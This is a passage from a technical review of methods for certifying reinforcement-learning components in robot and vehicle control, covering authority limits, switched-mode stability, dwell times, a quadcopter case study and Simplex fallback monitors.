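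Because of the square root, even a small amount of authority greatly enlarges the certified radius. A torque of only 0.036 newton-metres doubles it, because the proof uses the same $\gamma$ everywhere, even near the target, where the cost surface is normally flat and a small push raises the cost very little. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids part of this problem. It puts a fixed limit on a learned input that damps vibration in a vehicle's powertrain, and the limit's contribution to the certified radius is proportional to the limit rather than to its square root. The region the system cannot leave is then the smallest contour of the Lyapunov function that encloses a ball of that radius. This region can extend well beyond the ball if the contours are elongated, and the same caution applies to the arm's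 0.79.

Certified radii of this kind are often far larger than the errors that occur in practice. *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) studies a controller that plans by random sampling. It reports a certified bound on the order of 100 for a quantity that settled between 0.2 and 0.4 in simulation. A bound this loose can rule out divergence, but it is little help in judging whether an arm will hit something beside its path.

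### What "arbitrary policy outputs" covers

Kim and colleagues claim a certified error envelope "for arbitrary policy outputs". This phrase covers any sequence of torques the network could request, but everything else in the inequality is still assumed.

The disturbance budget is one such assumption. With the arm's constants it is $9.65 \times 0.05^2 / 2.02$, or about 0.012 newton-metres, while the actual leftover disturbances are some 80 times larger. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a disturbance above the budget enlarges the radius at which the error settles. For the exact limit without a ceiling, the consequence is worse. If the disturbance is 1 newton-metre and the network pushes the wrong way, the inequality allows the cost to rise by about 2 at every step, however large the error already is, because the limit hands the network all the pull that the budget has not reserved. The ceiling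 restores a guarantee, since the pull keeps growing after the learned torque has stopped. For a disturbance of 1 newton-metre, the radius is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.02 \times (1 + 3)}{9.65}} \approx 0.92$$

instead of 0.79. Reserving a realistic budget from the start would require $r = 0.46$, and the network would have to stay silent at the typical error of 0.1.

The constants also don't cover the worst case. Kim and colleagues set $c$ at the 10th percentile of the pull they recorded in undisturbed simulations, so the pull was weaker in a tenth of the recorded steps. They set $\gamma$ at the 90th percentile of the sensitivity in disturbed simulations, so up to a tenth of those steps may violate the inequality the proof relies on. They argue that the constants carry over to the real arm because the cost function is the same and they had matched the simulator to the arm. But $c$ and $\gamma$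 describe how the cost changes as the arm moves, so whether they carry over depends on how well the simulator reproduces that motion.

A constant can agree with all the recorded data and still be unsafe. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) tested a planning method that needs a bound on how quickly the model's error can change between nearby states. The experiment deliberately used a bound about 32 times too small. This bound was consistent with all the recorded data, yet in the test without measurement noise the method certified a plan whose path reached the obstacle. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), samples can support a guarantee with a stated probability, but such methods usually need independent samples from one distribution. A deterministic guarantee needs a known bound on how quickly the system's behaviour changes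 between samples. Percentiles from simulated runs provide neither kind of guarantee, partly because successive steps of one run are not independent.

The base controller may not satisfy the inequality either. The proof requires the cost of each step to be at least $c\|x\|^2$, which Kim and colleagues consider true by construction. Their cost penalises the tool's distance from its target, the joint speeds and the torques. But a six-joint arm can hold its tool at the same point with many different joint angles, so the distance penalty can be zero while the joint errors are large.

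Model predictive control also does not automatically tolerate disturbances. In *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) cite an earlier finding that some nonlinear versions are stable without disturbances but unstable under arbitrarily small ones. They prove robustness for a class of controllers whose plans must end in a suitable region around the target, but only for sufficiently small disturbances, and the theorem does not specify how small. The optimisation problem that Kim and colleagues write down has no such requirement, only a final penalty five times the usual one, which may be enough in practice, though they do not prove that it is.

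Kim and colleagues call the guarantee "conditional on the ISS properties of the baseline over its operating region", where ISS stands for input-to-state stability, the property that bounded disturbances cause bounded errors. They assume that a suitable region exists because computing it for a six-joint arm is intractable. Relaxing the limit makes this assumption more demanding, since the region must now contain errors of 0.79 or more.

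### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues simulated an adversarial policy that always pushed as hard as it could in the direction of the disturbance. With the limit off, the policy drove the error far above that of the conventional controller alone, but with the limit on, the error stayed inside the theoretical bound. This adversary maximises the harm in the inequality for a single step. A different sequence of pushes could do more harm over many steps, as the alternating push did to the crane arm.

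In another simulation, a sinusoidal disturbance gradually strengthened and then weakened. The deployed limit rose and fell with the error and stayed above the leftover disturbance throughout, so it never blocked a useful correction. Without the factor of 3.5, the limit would have been too low for most of the run.

The limit also helped during training. Without it, the reward collapsed at one point and took tens of iterations to recover, apparently because early exploration produced extreme torques. The reward never collapsed when the limit was in place, and the final error was lower. The comparison uses only a single training curve for each case, so chance may explain part of the difference.

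On the real arm, Kim and colleagues applied a sinusoidal disturbance, attached a 500-gram weight and varied the speed along the path between about 0.3 and 1.7 times its normal value. They ran ten trials for each condition and compared the results with those of the conventional controller and observer alone. The average error fell by 27.8 per cent on a circular path, from 25.7 to 18.5 mm, and by 16.7 per cent on a figure-eight, from 27.8 to 23.1 mm. The standard deviations between trials were at most 0.31 mm, so these differences are not noise. The improvement over the conventional controller and observer grew with joint speed.

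Kim and colleagues also shook the arm's base, which they had never done in training, and the network reduced the error in the shape of the path from 16.1 to 10.0 mm. At the joints, this shaking resembles the sinusoidal torques used in training. The hardware comparisons show that a network can be useful within the varying limit, but none included a fixed limit or an unlimited network, so they cannot show how much the variation contributes.

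A limit that widens with the error can also encourage the network to keep the error large. The arm's training reward depends on how well the network matches the leftover disturbance and has no term for tracking error. The network can fully cancel a disturbance of 1 newton-metre only when the error is at least 0.25, because the limit is below 1 newton-metre at smaller errors. If the reward is calculated from the torque after clipping, a network could score higher by keeping the error large enough to maintain a high limit. Nothing in the improved tracking suggests that this happened. A designer could reduce the incentive by penalising tracking error directly. A faulty sensor or a sudden jump in the commanded path can also widen the limit, since both raise the measured error.

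Kim and colleagues plan to tighten the envelope by estimating the disturbance instead of assuming that the network always pushes the wrong way. If that estimate came from a trained network, the guarantee would depend on the estimate's accuracy, so it would no longer hold for all outputs.

### Other ways to vary the limit

Some designs widen the limit without deriving it from a proof. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* strengthens the learned correction as the robot's performance drops and weakens it as the robot recovers, always within a fixed maximum. The paper says its mathematical result about the corrections is "not a stability theorem". If the correction itself causes the drop, this rule strengthens it and can make performance worse. The arm's exact limit has the same feedback, but if the assumptions hold, the conventional controller's pull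 grows at least as fast as the network's authority.

The fixed cap of Betteti and colleagues is the smallest ratio of energy loss to possible energy gain per unit of input at the edge of an invariant set. If disturbances are present, they first subtract from the loss the energy that the worst disturbance could add, which plays the same role as the arm's budget. Their condition also has a version that varies inside the set:

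$$g(z)^{\top} u \;\le\; \ell(z) + \alpha\big(\varepsilon - V(z)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which the input $u$ adds energy in state $z$, $\ell(z)$ is the rate at which the system loses it, and $\varepsilon$ is the energy at the edge of the set. The function $\alpha$ is zero at the edge and increases towards the inside. The input may therefore add energy quickly deep inside the set, but this allowance shrinks as the state nears the edge. An input that moves the system along an energy contour adds no energy, so it uses none of the allowance.

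The arm's limit varies in the opposite direction, from zero near the target to its maximum far away. It protects the return to a path by letting the network act only when the controller's pull toward that path is stronger than needed. The edge condition protects only the boundary of the set. It allows a learned component to shake the plant or hold it at an undesirable point as long as the state stays inside the set, so an optimising component has more room for harmful behaviour than under the arm's limit.

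The choice of set affects the cap in ways that are hard to guess. Betteti and colleagues studied a mass with two resting positions, whose energy surface has two bowls joined by a low ridge. When they enlarged the set around one bowl, the cap fell as the set's edge approached the top of the ridge, because the surface is flat there and the system loses little energy. The cap rose again once the set included both bowls.

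The resulting caps were fairly tight, at about 0.2 times the root-mean-square input in the validation data for a model of a three-link pendulum and about 0.4 times for the mass with two resting positions. Betteti and colleagues found the edge by searching outwards from the bottom of the bowl in random directions, and took the smallest ratio among the points they reached. They describe these caps as numerical estimates, since a point between the samples could have a lower ratio. To turn such an estimate into a guarantee for the model, an engineer would need a proven bound on how much the ratio can change between neighbouring samples.

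## Choosing operating modes that are safe in any order

When a learned component can only choose from a list of prepared modes, the remaining danger comes from the order and timing of its choices.

### Stable modes that are unstable together

Heemels, Lehmann and colleagues (2009), in *Introduction to hybrid systems*, point out that switching between two stable linear systems can produce an unstable one. A plant with only two state variables is enough to demonstrate it. Suppose the plant obeys $\dot x = A_1x$ in one mode and $\dot x = A_2x$ in the other, with

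$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -100 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the plant stays in either mode, its state spirals in towards the origin, circling it about five times a second and shrinking by a factor of about 2.7 every second. Each turn is close to an ellipse whose long axis is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, times the length of its short axis. The long axis is vertical in mode 1 and horizontal in mode 2.

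Suppose the plant starts at the point (1, 0) in mode 1. A quarter turn takes 0.05 seconds and carries the state to the vertical axis, where its distance from the origin is $\sqrt{10}\,e^{-0.05}$, or about 3.0. If the plant then switches to mode 2, the next quarter turn follows the wide ellipse and multiplies the distance by 3.0 again. If the modes keep alternating every quarter turn, the state is 82 times as far from the origin after 0.2 seconds as it was at the start, and the distance continues to grow without limit.

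The rule behind this is to use mode 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs and mode 2 when they have the same sign, which is simple enough for any network to learn. The example appears with these two matrices in lecture slides from TU Delft. The idea is usually credited to Branicky's *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (1998). *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* follows Branicky's example to build a similar rule that changes mode at both the axes and the diagonals.

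Engineers have long used switched controllers without a proof that the switching is safe. For example, one type of aircraft control system switches between two conventional controllers, and engineers had tested its stability only by extensive simulation. In *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, Branicky (1995) proved that such systems are stable for a realistic set of cases.

A tester can easily miss the dangerous order in simulation. Suppose the two modes lose energy faster, so that the diagonal entries of both matrices are −26 instead of −1. Under the original rule of switching at every quarter turn, the state now shrinks by 13 per cent each time. But if each switch comes about 13 degrees before the state reaches the axis, the state grows by 11 per cent per quarter turn, so a tester who tried only the original rule would pass an unsafe pair of modes.

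Even testing every repeating (periodic) schedule would not show that the modes are safe in any order. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a system with four modes that settles under every periodic schedule but is not uniformly exponentially stable under arbitrary switching. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues explain in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that arbitrary switching is stable if every periodic schedule shrinks the state by at least some fixed margin, but there are infinitely many schedules to check. For systems that move in discrete time steps, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether switching keeps the state bounded. Engineers therefore rely on conditions that guarantee safety when they hold but may reject some safe lists of modes.

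### One certificate for every mode

A common certificate is one Lyapunov function that decreases under every mode. Engineers usually look for a quadratic one, $V(x) = x^{\top}Px$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix that makes $V$ positive everywhere except at the origin. In mode $i$, the function changes at the rate

$$\dot V = x^{\top}\left(A_i^{\top}P + PA_i\right)x ,$$

so it decreases in every mode if

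$$A_i^{\top}P + PA_i \preceq -Q \quad \text{for every mode } i .$$

Here $Q$ is another positive matrix, and the inequality means that $V$ falls at a rate of at least $x^{\top}Qx$ at every state. A switch changes the direction of motion but not the state, so $V$ does not jump and keeps falling however often the component switches. This is an all-outputs proof because it does not depend on how the component chooses modes.

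A computer can search for $P$ efficiently. $P$ has three unknown entries for a plant with two state variables and 105 for one with 14. Every condition is linear in these entries, so the average of two solutions is also a solution, and the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. Standard solvers for such linear matrix inequalities either find a $P$ or prove that none exists.

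For the two modes above, a proof that none exists is short enough to check by hand. Take

$$X_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 45 & -1 \\ -1 & 45 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 45 & 1 \\ 1 & 45 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices are positive, and multiplying out gives

$$A_1X_1 + X_1A_1^{\top} + A_2X_2 + X_2A_2^{\top} = 0 .$$

If a suitable $P$ existed, multiplying the left side by $P$ and summing the diagonal entries would give a negative number, but the sum is zero. Shorten and colleagues also give a quicker test for two modes with two state variables. A common quadratic certificate exists exactly when neither $A_1A_2$ nor $A_1A_2^{-1}$ has a negative real eigenvalue. Here $A_1A_2$ has two, about −100 and −9998.

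Once a solver returns a $P$, the engineer should check it by substituting it into the inequality, because a small error can make it invalid. TalTech's *Stability of Hybrid Systems*, a lecture that uses the same $A_1$, prints a $P$ for that mode alone. This $P$ solves the equation with the two transposes swapped, and its $V$ rises at the point (1, 0) instead of falling. Swapping the two diagonal entries of $P$ corrects the mistake.

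Requiring a quadratic function makes the test stricter than necessary. Suppose again that the modes lose energy faster, with diagonal entries of $-d$. A common quadratic certificate exists only if $d$ is above 45, but the state decays to zero under even the worst possible switching once $d$ exceeds about 29. Between these values, the modes are safe in any order but fail the quadratic test. According to Shorten and colleagues, every linear system that is exponentially stable under arbitrary switching has a common Lyapunov function, but its contours can be arbitrarily complicated. Searching for functions with flat-sided contours rather than elliptical ones covers more cases, but it becomes impractical beyond a few state variables.

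The inequality is linear in $A_i$ as well as in $P$, so a certificate for a list of modes also covers every weighted average of them. An engineer who has certified the most extreme settings can therefore let the component blend them continuously without a new proof.

A common certificate of this kind requires every mode to steer the plant towards the same resting point, but many lists of modes don't meet this requirement. Heemels and colleagues use a thermostat as their first example, which switches a heater between "on" and "off". The house would get too hot or too cold if either mode ran indefinitely, so the thermostat changes mode at set temperatures. A learned component that chose freely between the modes could leave the heater on. Such a list needs limits on when each mode may run, or a fallback controller that takes over at the edge of the safe range.

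### Holding each mode long enough

If no common certificate exists, the engineer can require the component to hold each mode for a minimum time, called the dwell time. Each mode then has its own Lyapunov function. At a switch, the new mode's function may assign the same state a higher value than the old one did, so the component has to stay in the new mode until the value has decayed by more than that increase.

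In the example, suitable functions are

$$V_1 = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2, \qquad V_2 = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2 .$$

Each falls by the factor $e^{-2t}$ while its own mode is active. At a switch, the new function can be at most 10 times the old one, and it reaches that ratio when the state is on an axis. The decay wins if $10\,e^{-2\tau} < 1$, so the dwell time $\tau$ must exceed

$$\frac{\ln 10}{2} \approx 1.15 \text{ seconds}.$$

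The state makes almost six full turns in that time. The bound is nearly exact, even though the instability needs only quarter turns. Switching after every 23 quarter turns, or 1.142 seconds, still makes the state grow by about 0.9 per cent per switch.

For other systems the gap can be much larger. Shorten and colleagues describe a standard formula, $\ln\mu/(2(\lambda_0-\lambda))$, where $\mu$ is the largest possible jump, $\lambda_0$ is a decay rate that every mode achieves, and $\lambda$ is the rate the engineer wants to keep after switching. They call it remarkable that no one had found an exact minimum even for simple classes of systems. Later work narrowed the gap. According to *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024), researchers now have necessary and sufficient conditions for linear systems with a fixed dwell time and can compute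 bounds with linear matrix inequalities.

A dwell time guarantees that the state eventually shrinks, but it can grow first. In the example, it can reach 3.16 times its initial distance, so the safe set has to leave room for that growth. The dwell time also delays switching when the learned component has made a bad choice and a quick change would help. A sensible design therefore keeps the timer outside the learned component and exempts the switch to a fallback controller.

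A looser version limits the average switching rate. The component may switch at most $N_0 + T/\tau$ times in any period of length $T$, where $N_0$ is an allowance for short bursts. The state still shrinks in the long run for any finite $N_0$ if $\tau$ is long enough. However, $N_0 = 4$ still permits the 82-fold growth in the example, so a small $N_0$ helps limit the largest excursion.

A supervisor can also use the Lyapunov functions instead of a timer. Branicky (1993) proves in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* that a system stays near its resting point if each mode's function is lower whenever the plant enters that mode than when the plant last left it. In the unstable example, $V_1$ is about 9 when the plant leaves mode 1 and about 820 when it returns a quarter turn later, so a supervisor that compared the two values would block the switch back to mode 1. Unlike a timer, this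 check needs an accurate measurement of the state.

Some pairs of modes are stable only under a particular switching rule. *Stability via multiple Lyapunov functions* describes two modes that have no common quadratic certificate, but the plant settles if it switches between them whenever the state crosses the vertical axis. The same two modes become unstable if the plant switches at every quarter turn, because each quarter turn can increase the state's distance from equilibrium by 27 per cent. If a trained network replaces the original rule, the original proof no longer applies, and an engineer has to prove stability again for the network's choices.

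Calculating a dwell time normally requires a model of every mode. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns dwell times from noisy measurements of the state when the modes are linear but their equations are unknown. After each switch, the algorithm is given the next mode and decides how long to wait and how strongly to control the plant in the meantime. In the paper's motivating example, a doctor chooses a patient's next treatment. The algorithm would set the dose and the time of the change, because changing too early could destabilise the patient's condition.

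The safety condition limits how the state may grow from one switch to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_{k+1}\|^2 \le \bar\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x_k\|^2 + \bar\beta\,\sigma^2 ,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at the $k$-th switch, $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, and $\bar\alpha$ is a number below 1 that the designer chooses. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, the average squared size eventually settles at or below $2\bar\beta\sigma^2$. The condition concerns averages at the moments of switching, so a single patient could still have a dangerous excursion, and the state could be larger between switches.

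Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues also bound the regret, which measures how much worse their controller performs than one that knows the equations. Apart from logarithmic factors, the first term of the bound grows with the number of switches to the power 3/4, so its average per switch halves when there are 16 times as many switches. A second term counts "malignant" switches, which tend to increase the regret from later switches. If these remain a fixed share of all switches, the average bound per switch does not fall to zero. An estimated dwell time is a weaker limit on a learned component than one calculated from a known model, because its safety depends on the data.

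### A certified list of 81 settings for a quadcopter

In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) applied a common certificate to a simulated quadcopter. A conventional controller flies it along a smooth path and then holds it in a hover. The learned component can only choose among 81 settings of the controller's gains. These combine three response speeds along each of three axes (0.8, 1 and 1.2 times a nominal value) with three settings for yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis.

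The controller uses a model of the aircraft to cancel its nonlinear behaviour, a technique called dynamic inversion. What remains is a linear equation for the tracking error $z$, which consists of 14 numbers: the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) along each axis, plus the yaw angle and its rate. With setting $i$ the error obeys

$$\dot z = A_i z - B\,r^{(4)}(t) ,$$

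where $r^{(4)}$ is the fourth derivative of the planned path. This term acts as a disturbance, since the feedback does not anticipate it.

The theorem assumes that one $P$ satisfies the inequality for all 81 settings. The function $V = z^{\top}Pz$ then obeys

$$\dot V \le -\alpha\,\|z\|^2 + \beta\,\|r^{(4)}\|^2 ,$$

with the same constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ whichever setting is active. The first term pulls the error back, and the second is the most that the path can push it out. If the path's fourth derivative never exceeds $\bar r_4$, the set $V \le \rho$ is invariant under any order of switching as long as

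$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}(P)\,\beta}{\alpha}\,\bar r_4^{\,2} \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; \rho_{\text{safe}} ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(P)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $P$. The lower limit makes the set large enough for the pull at its edge to beat the push. The upper limit, $\rho_{\text{safe}}$, makes it small enough to fit inside the permitted error bounds. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, the engineer has to plan a gentler path, accept larger errors or choose different settings.

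The theorem makes no assumption about the network, so it also covers the network's random choices during training. Tsai and colleagues therefore used no safety penalty in the reward and no runtime filter. The reward penalises errors, tilting, control effort and changes of setting. The network estimates the long-term reward of each of the 81 settings, selects the best and keeps it for 0.1 seconds.

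To check that the aircraft starts inside the certified set, Tsai and colleagues evaluated $V$ at the 64 corners of the box of possible starting errors. The corners are enough because $V$ is bowl-shaped, so its maximum over the box is at a corner. The highest value was 0.11 per cent of $\rho$, so ordinary flights began far from the edge of the certified set.

They therefore also started flights much closer to the edge, at five levels from 5 to 90 per cent of $\rho$. At each level, they flew from 20 starting states with each of seven policies: a fixed setting, five trained networks and random switching. In all 700 flights, $V$ stayed at or below $\rho$ and no actuator reached its limit. These flights mainly test whether the dynamic inversion works as assumed, since the theorem already covers the linear equation. None of the seven policies searched for the most harmful order of settings, which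 would have been a stricter test of that assumption.

The networks improved the hover slightly. Over 40 test scenarios, they reduced the average error by 17.9 per cent, from 13.3 mm with the fixed setting to 10.9 mm, and the aircraft arrived 0.009 seconds earlier. On 40 new scenarios the reduction was 18.7 per cent. Holding each setting for at least 0.2 seconds cut the number of switches by 46 per cent and still reduced the error by 16.6 per cent, so the designer could protect the actuators from needless switching with little loss of accuracy. Tsai and colleagues chose the fixed setting in advance because it was the middle of the library. The best of the 81 settings might have performed better, so some of the improvement may not require switching.

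### Flying outside the model

Tsai and colleagues trained another set of networks on a comparison library with a wider range of response speeds, 0.6, 1 and 1.6 times nominal. Each of its 81 settings is stable alone, but the solver found no common quadratic certificate, and the best margin it reached was $-1.56\times10^{-5}$. This doesn't prove that switching is unsafe, since another kind of certificate might exist. The table gives the share of flights that arrived on time and the average hover error of those that arrived and stayed at the target.

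| Condition | Fixed setting | Network, certified library | Network, comparison library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100%, 13.2 mm | 100%, 10.7 mm | 100%, 12.1 mm |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100%, 125 mm | 82%, 99 mm | 100%, 125 mm |
| Wrong mass, inertia and actuator strength | 20%, 39 mm | 22.5%, 50 mm | 6.5%, 36 mm |
| Sensor noise | 100%, 13.8 mm | 100%, 11.4 mm | 100%, 12.6 mm |
| Delay of 60 ms | 100%, 14.1 mm | 100%, 12.8 mm | 81.5%, 330 mm |
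| Wind of 1.5 m/s, wrong model, noise and delay together | 10%, 89 mm | 12.5%, 83 mm | 0% |

Every flight with the fixed setting or the certified library stayed physically safe in these conditions, meaning it kept within limits on altitude, sideways distance and tilt. The comparison library was equally safe until the sensor readings arrived 60 ms late. Then only 2 per cent of its flights were safe, although most flights had reached the target on time before failing. None of its flights was safe with all the disturbances together. Ordinary tests had not revealed this weakness.

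The common certificate may not explain the difference, because it does not cover delay. Another possible explanation is the comparison library's wider range of speeds. In a linear loop, making every response 1.6 times as fast has the same effect as making the delay 1.6 times as long. For the library's fastest settings, a 60 ms delay is therefore roughly equivalent to 96 ms at nominal speed. When Tsai and colleagues increased the delay to 100 ms, every policy failed, including the fixed nominal setting, which never switches. So the comparison library may have failed because some of its settings cannot tolerate the delay even without switching. Flying one of those settings on its own would help to separate the two explanations.

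The network with the certified library sometimes did worse than the fixed setting. In a wind of 2 m/s it missed the deadline in 18 per cent of flights, while the fixed setting never did. When the model was wrong, the network's average hover error was 27 per cent larger than the fixed setting's, although the averages cover only flights that arrived and so partly compare different scenarios. The certificate does not guarantee performance, and a network that has learned good choices for one aircraft can make poor ones for another.

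### What the certificate leaves out

Tsai and colleagues state that the theorem holds only if the model is exact, the actuators do not reach their limits and the dynamic inversion remains well defined. The theorem also does not cover delay, wind or sensor noise, because the only disturbance in the equation is the planned path. It assumes continuous feedback, but the simulated controller updates its command every 20 ms.

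An engineer can include some of these in the proof. If the delay is known, the engineer can add the commands still on their way to the motors to the state, and the solver can look for a discrete-time certificate for this larger system. The engineer can also model bounded wind as a second disturbance, which raises the lower limit on $\rho$. Both changes make a certificate harder to find and may force the engineer to remove the fastest settings. Saturation is more difficult to include, because the aircraft no longer obeys any of the 81 equations once a motor reaches its limit. The engineer has to show that no certified state requires enough thrust to reach that limit, or shrink the certified set until this is true.

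The certificate also covers only the hazards that the error bounds express. The starting box allows position errors of up to 5 cm sideways and 3 cm vertically. Since $V$ grows with the square of the error, an error about 30 times as large as the worst corner of this box lies on the edge of the certified set. That allows the aircraft to be 0.89 m too low. The path starts at a height of 1 m, so the aircraft could be 11 cm above the ground, which is below the 15 cm minimum that Tsai and colleagues use as their own test of physical safety. The equation also leaves out obstacles beside the path and people under it.

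Within the model, however, a common certificate restricts a harmful component more than most bounds on a learned output do. A capped correction can hold the plant away from its target indefinitely. Once the quadcopter's planned path has ended, $V$ falls under every setting, so even a component that always chose the worst setting could only delay the aircraft's return. It could still wear out the motors by changing settings ten times a second, because the reward penalises switching but doesn't prevent it. It could also choose the most aggressive settings when the error is large, which brings the motors closer to saturation, where the certificate no longer applies.

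## Deciding when a fallback controller takes over

The quadcopter needed no supervisor because, within its model, it could switch between the listed settings in any order and remain safe. Many plants have no such list, and an output limit that is always safe may leave a learned controller too weak to be useful. An engineer can then give the learned controller more authority and withdraw it whenever the plant gets too close to danger. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which consists of a learned controller, a verified fallback controller and a monitor that decides in every control period which of the two drives the plant.

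Simplex predates learned controllers of this kind. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented it as a way to upgrade control software while a plant was running, even if the new software contained errors. One of their examples is a factory that never adopted a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. Simplex combines two different controllers, which may compute different commands. Running copies of one program on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't make upgrades safe. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

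Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that a command of unknown quality is safe to execute if the simple controller can still stabilise the plant afterwards. The monitor therefore does not have to judge whether the command is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex, optimised software for normal control and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should always fly within the range that these older laws can stabilise.

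### The recoverability rule

A state is recoverable if the fallback, taking over there, keeps the plant in the safe set from then on. Let $R$ be the set of all such states. The monitor cannot wait until the plant reaches the edge of $R$, because each decision lasts for a whole control period $T$. It has to consider every state that the plant could reach from its current state $x$ by the end of the period, under any output within the learned component's limits. If $\text{Reach}_T(x)$ is the set of these states, the learned controller may keep control only if

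$$\text{Reach}_T(x) \subseteq R$$

and the plant cannot leave the safe set during the period.

The proof covers all outputs of the learned controller and proceeds one period at a time. Suppose the plant is in $R$ when a period begins. If the condition holds, the plant is still in $R$ when the period ends. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over immediately and safely, because the current state is recoverable. Either way, the next period also begins in $R$, so a plant that starts in a recoverable state stays safe forever.

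A less cautious monitor checks only the command the network has just proposed. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls a command unrecoverable if it would take the plant out of $R$ within one time step, and its monitor switches to the fallback when the network proposes one. This is still an all-outputs proof, because the monitor checks every command, whatever its origin. The check gives the learned controller more freedom, but it can start only after the network has finished, whereas a rule that covers every permitted output can run before the network proposes a command. Nothing may alter the command after the check.

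### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$. The learned controller may accelerate by at most $a$, and the fallback brakes at $b$. In the worst case, the car accelerates at $a$ for one whole period and only then starts to brake. The gap $d$ must therefore satisfy

$$d \;\ge\; vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms give the distance covered during the period, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. At 20 m/s, with $a = 2$ m/s², $b = 6$ m/s² and a period of 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2.01 m, reaches 20.2 m/s and needs another 34.0 m to stop, for a required gap of about 36.0 m. With a period of 0.5 seconds, the car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s, so the required gap is about 47.0 m. A car that started braking immediately would need 33.3 m.

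A tighter limit on the learned output directly reduces the required gap:

| Cap on learned acceleration (m/s²) | Gap with a 0.1 s period | Gap with a 0.5 s period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.3 m | 43.3 m |
| 1 | 35.7 m | 45.1 m |
| 2 | 36.0 m | 47.0 m |
| 4 | 36.7 m | 50.8 m |

Most of the saving comes from the lower speed when braking starts. The cap matters much more when the monitor is slow, because a large output then has longer to act. An engineer with only slow monitor hardware can therefore partly compensate with a tighter cap, although most of the extra distance is what the car travels at 20 m/s while it waits for the next decision.

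Checking only the proposed command removes some of this caution. With a period of 0.5 seconds, the monitor would require 47.0 m if the network proposed full acceleration, but 43.3 m if it proposed a steady speed and 33.3 m for full braking. The calculation should also include the fallback's delay. If the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels about 6 m further before it starts to slow down.

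### Computing the rule for other plants

A one-line formula describes the car's recoverable states, but most plants have no such formula. One alternative is a barrier certificate, a function $h$ of the state that is negative in every unsafe state. Where $h$ is positive, the fallback can provably keep the plant safe, so the monitor only has to predict whether $h$ will stay positive for one more period.

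Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, make this prediction with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the current value of $h$ and its rates of change:

$$\hat h = h + \dot h\,T + \tfrac12\ddot h\,T^2 + \dots$$

The monitor switches to the fallback if $\hat h - \lambda \le 0$, where $\lambda$ is the largest possible error of the expansion. It also switches if the state could leave the range for which $\lambda$ is valid within one period. All this takes only a few polynomial evaluations.

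The case study is a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controls the solar panels' voltage, which must stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts, and the control period is 3.2 milliseconds. In one test, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the fallback at an average of 492.1 volts, just below the limit of 494.4 and about three control periods before the voltage would have passed it. In runs with the trained network, the voltage reached its target roughly 30 per cent sooner than with the fallback, and the monitor never switched to the fallback.

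The proof treats $\hat h - \lambda$ as a lower bound on $h$ throughout the period, but the formula predicts $h$ only at the end. In principle, $h$ could fall below zero and recover between two samples. This is unlikely to matter within 3.2 milliseconds, but an engineer with a slower loop should check the lowest value of the expansion over the whole period.

With reachability analysis, the monitor encloses the plant's possible states, as Kresse and colleagues do with boxes, but repeats the calculation in every period and allows for sensor errors and disturbances. This method needs no certificate for the whole state space, and the calculation can be fast for linear equations. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues timed it on a laptop for seven simulated robots with 28 state variables in total. It took about 1.5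 milliseconds with uncertain sensor readings and 2 milliseconds with disturbances at every step, while the robots' control period was 300 milliseconds.

The calculation is harder for nonlinear plants. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that each step encloses a curved set of states in a simpler shape. The excess accumulates, so the monitor switches to the fallback too early, and methods that limit the excess are usually too slow to run during operation. Their method does the slow calculations at design time for many ranges of operating conditions. The monitor then combines the results that fit the current conditions and can choose between several verified fallbacks, subject to dwell times.

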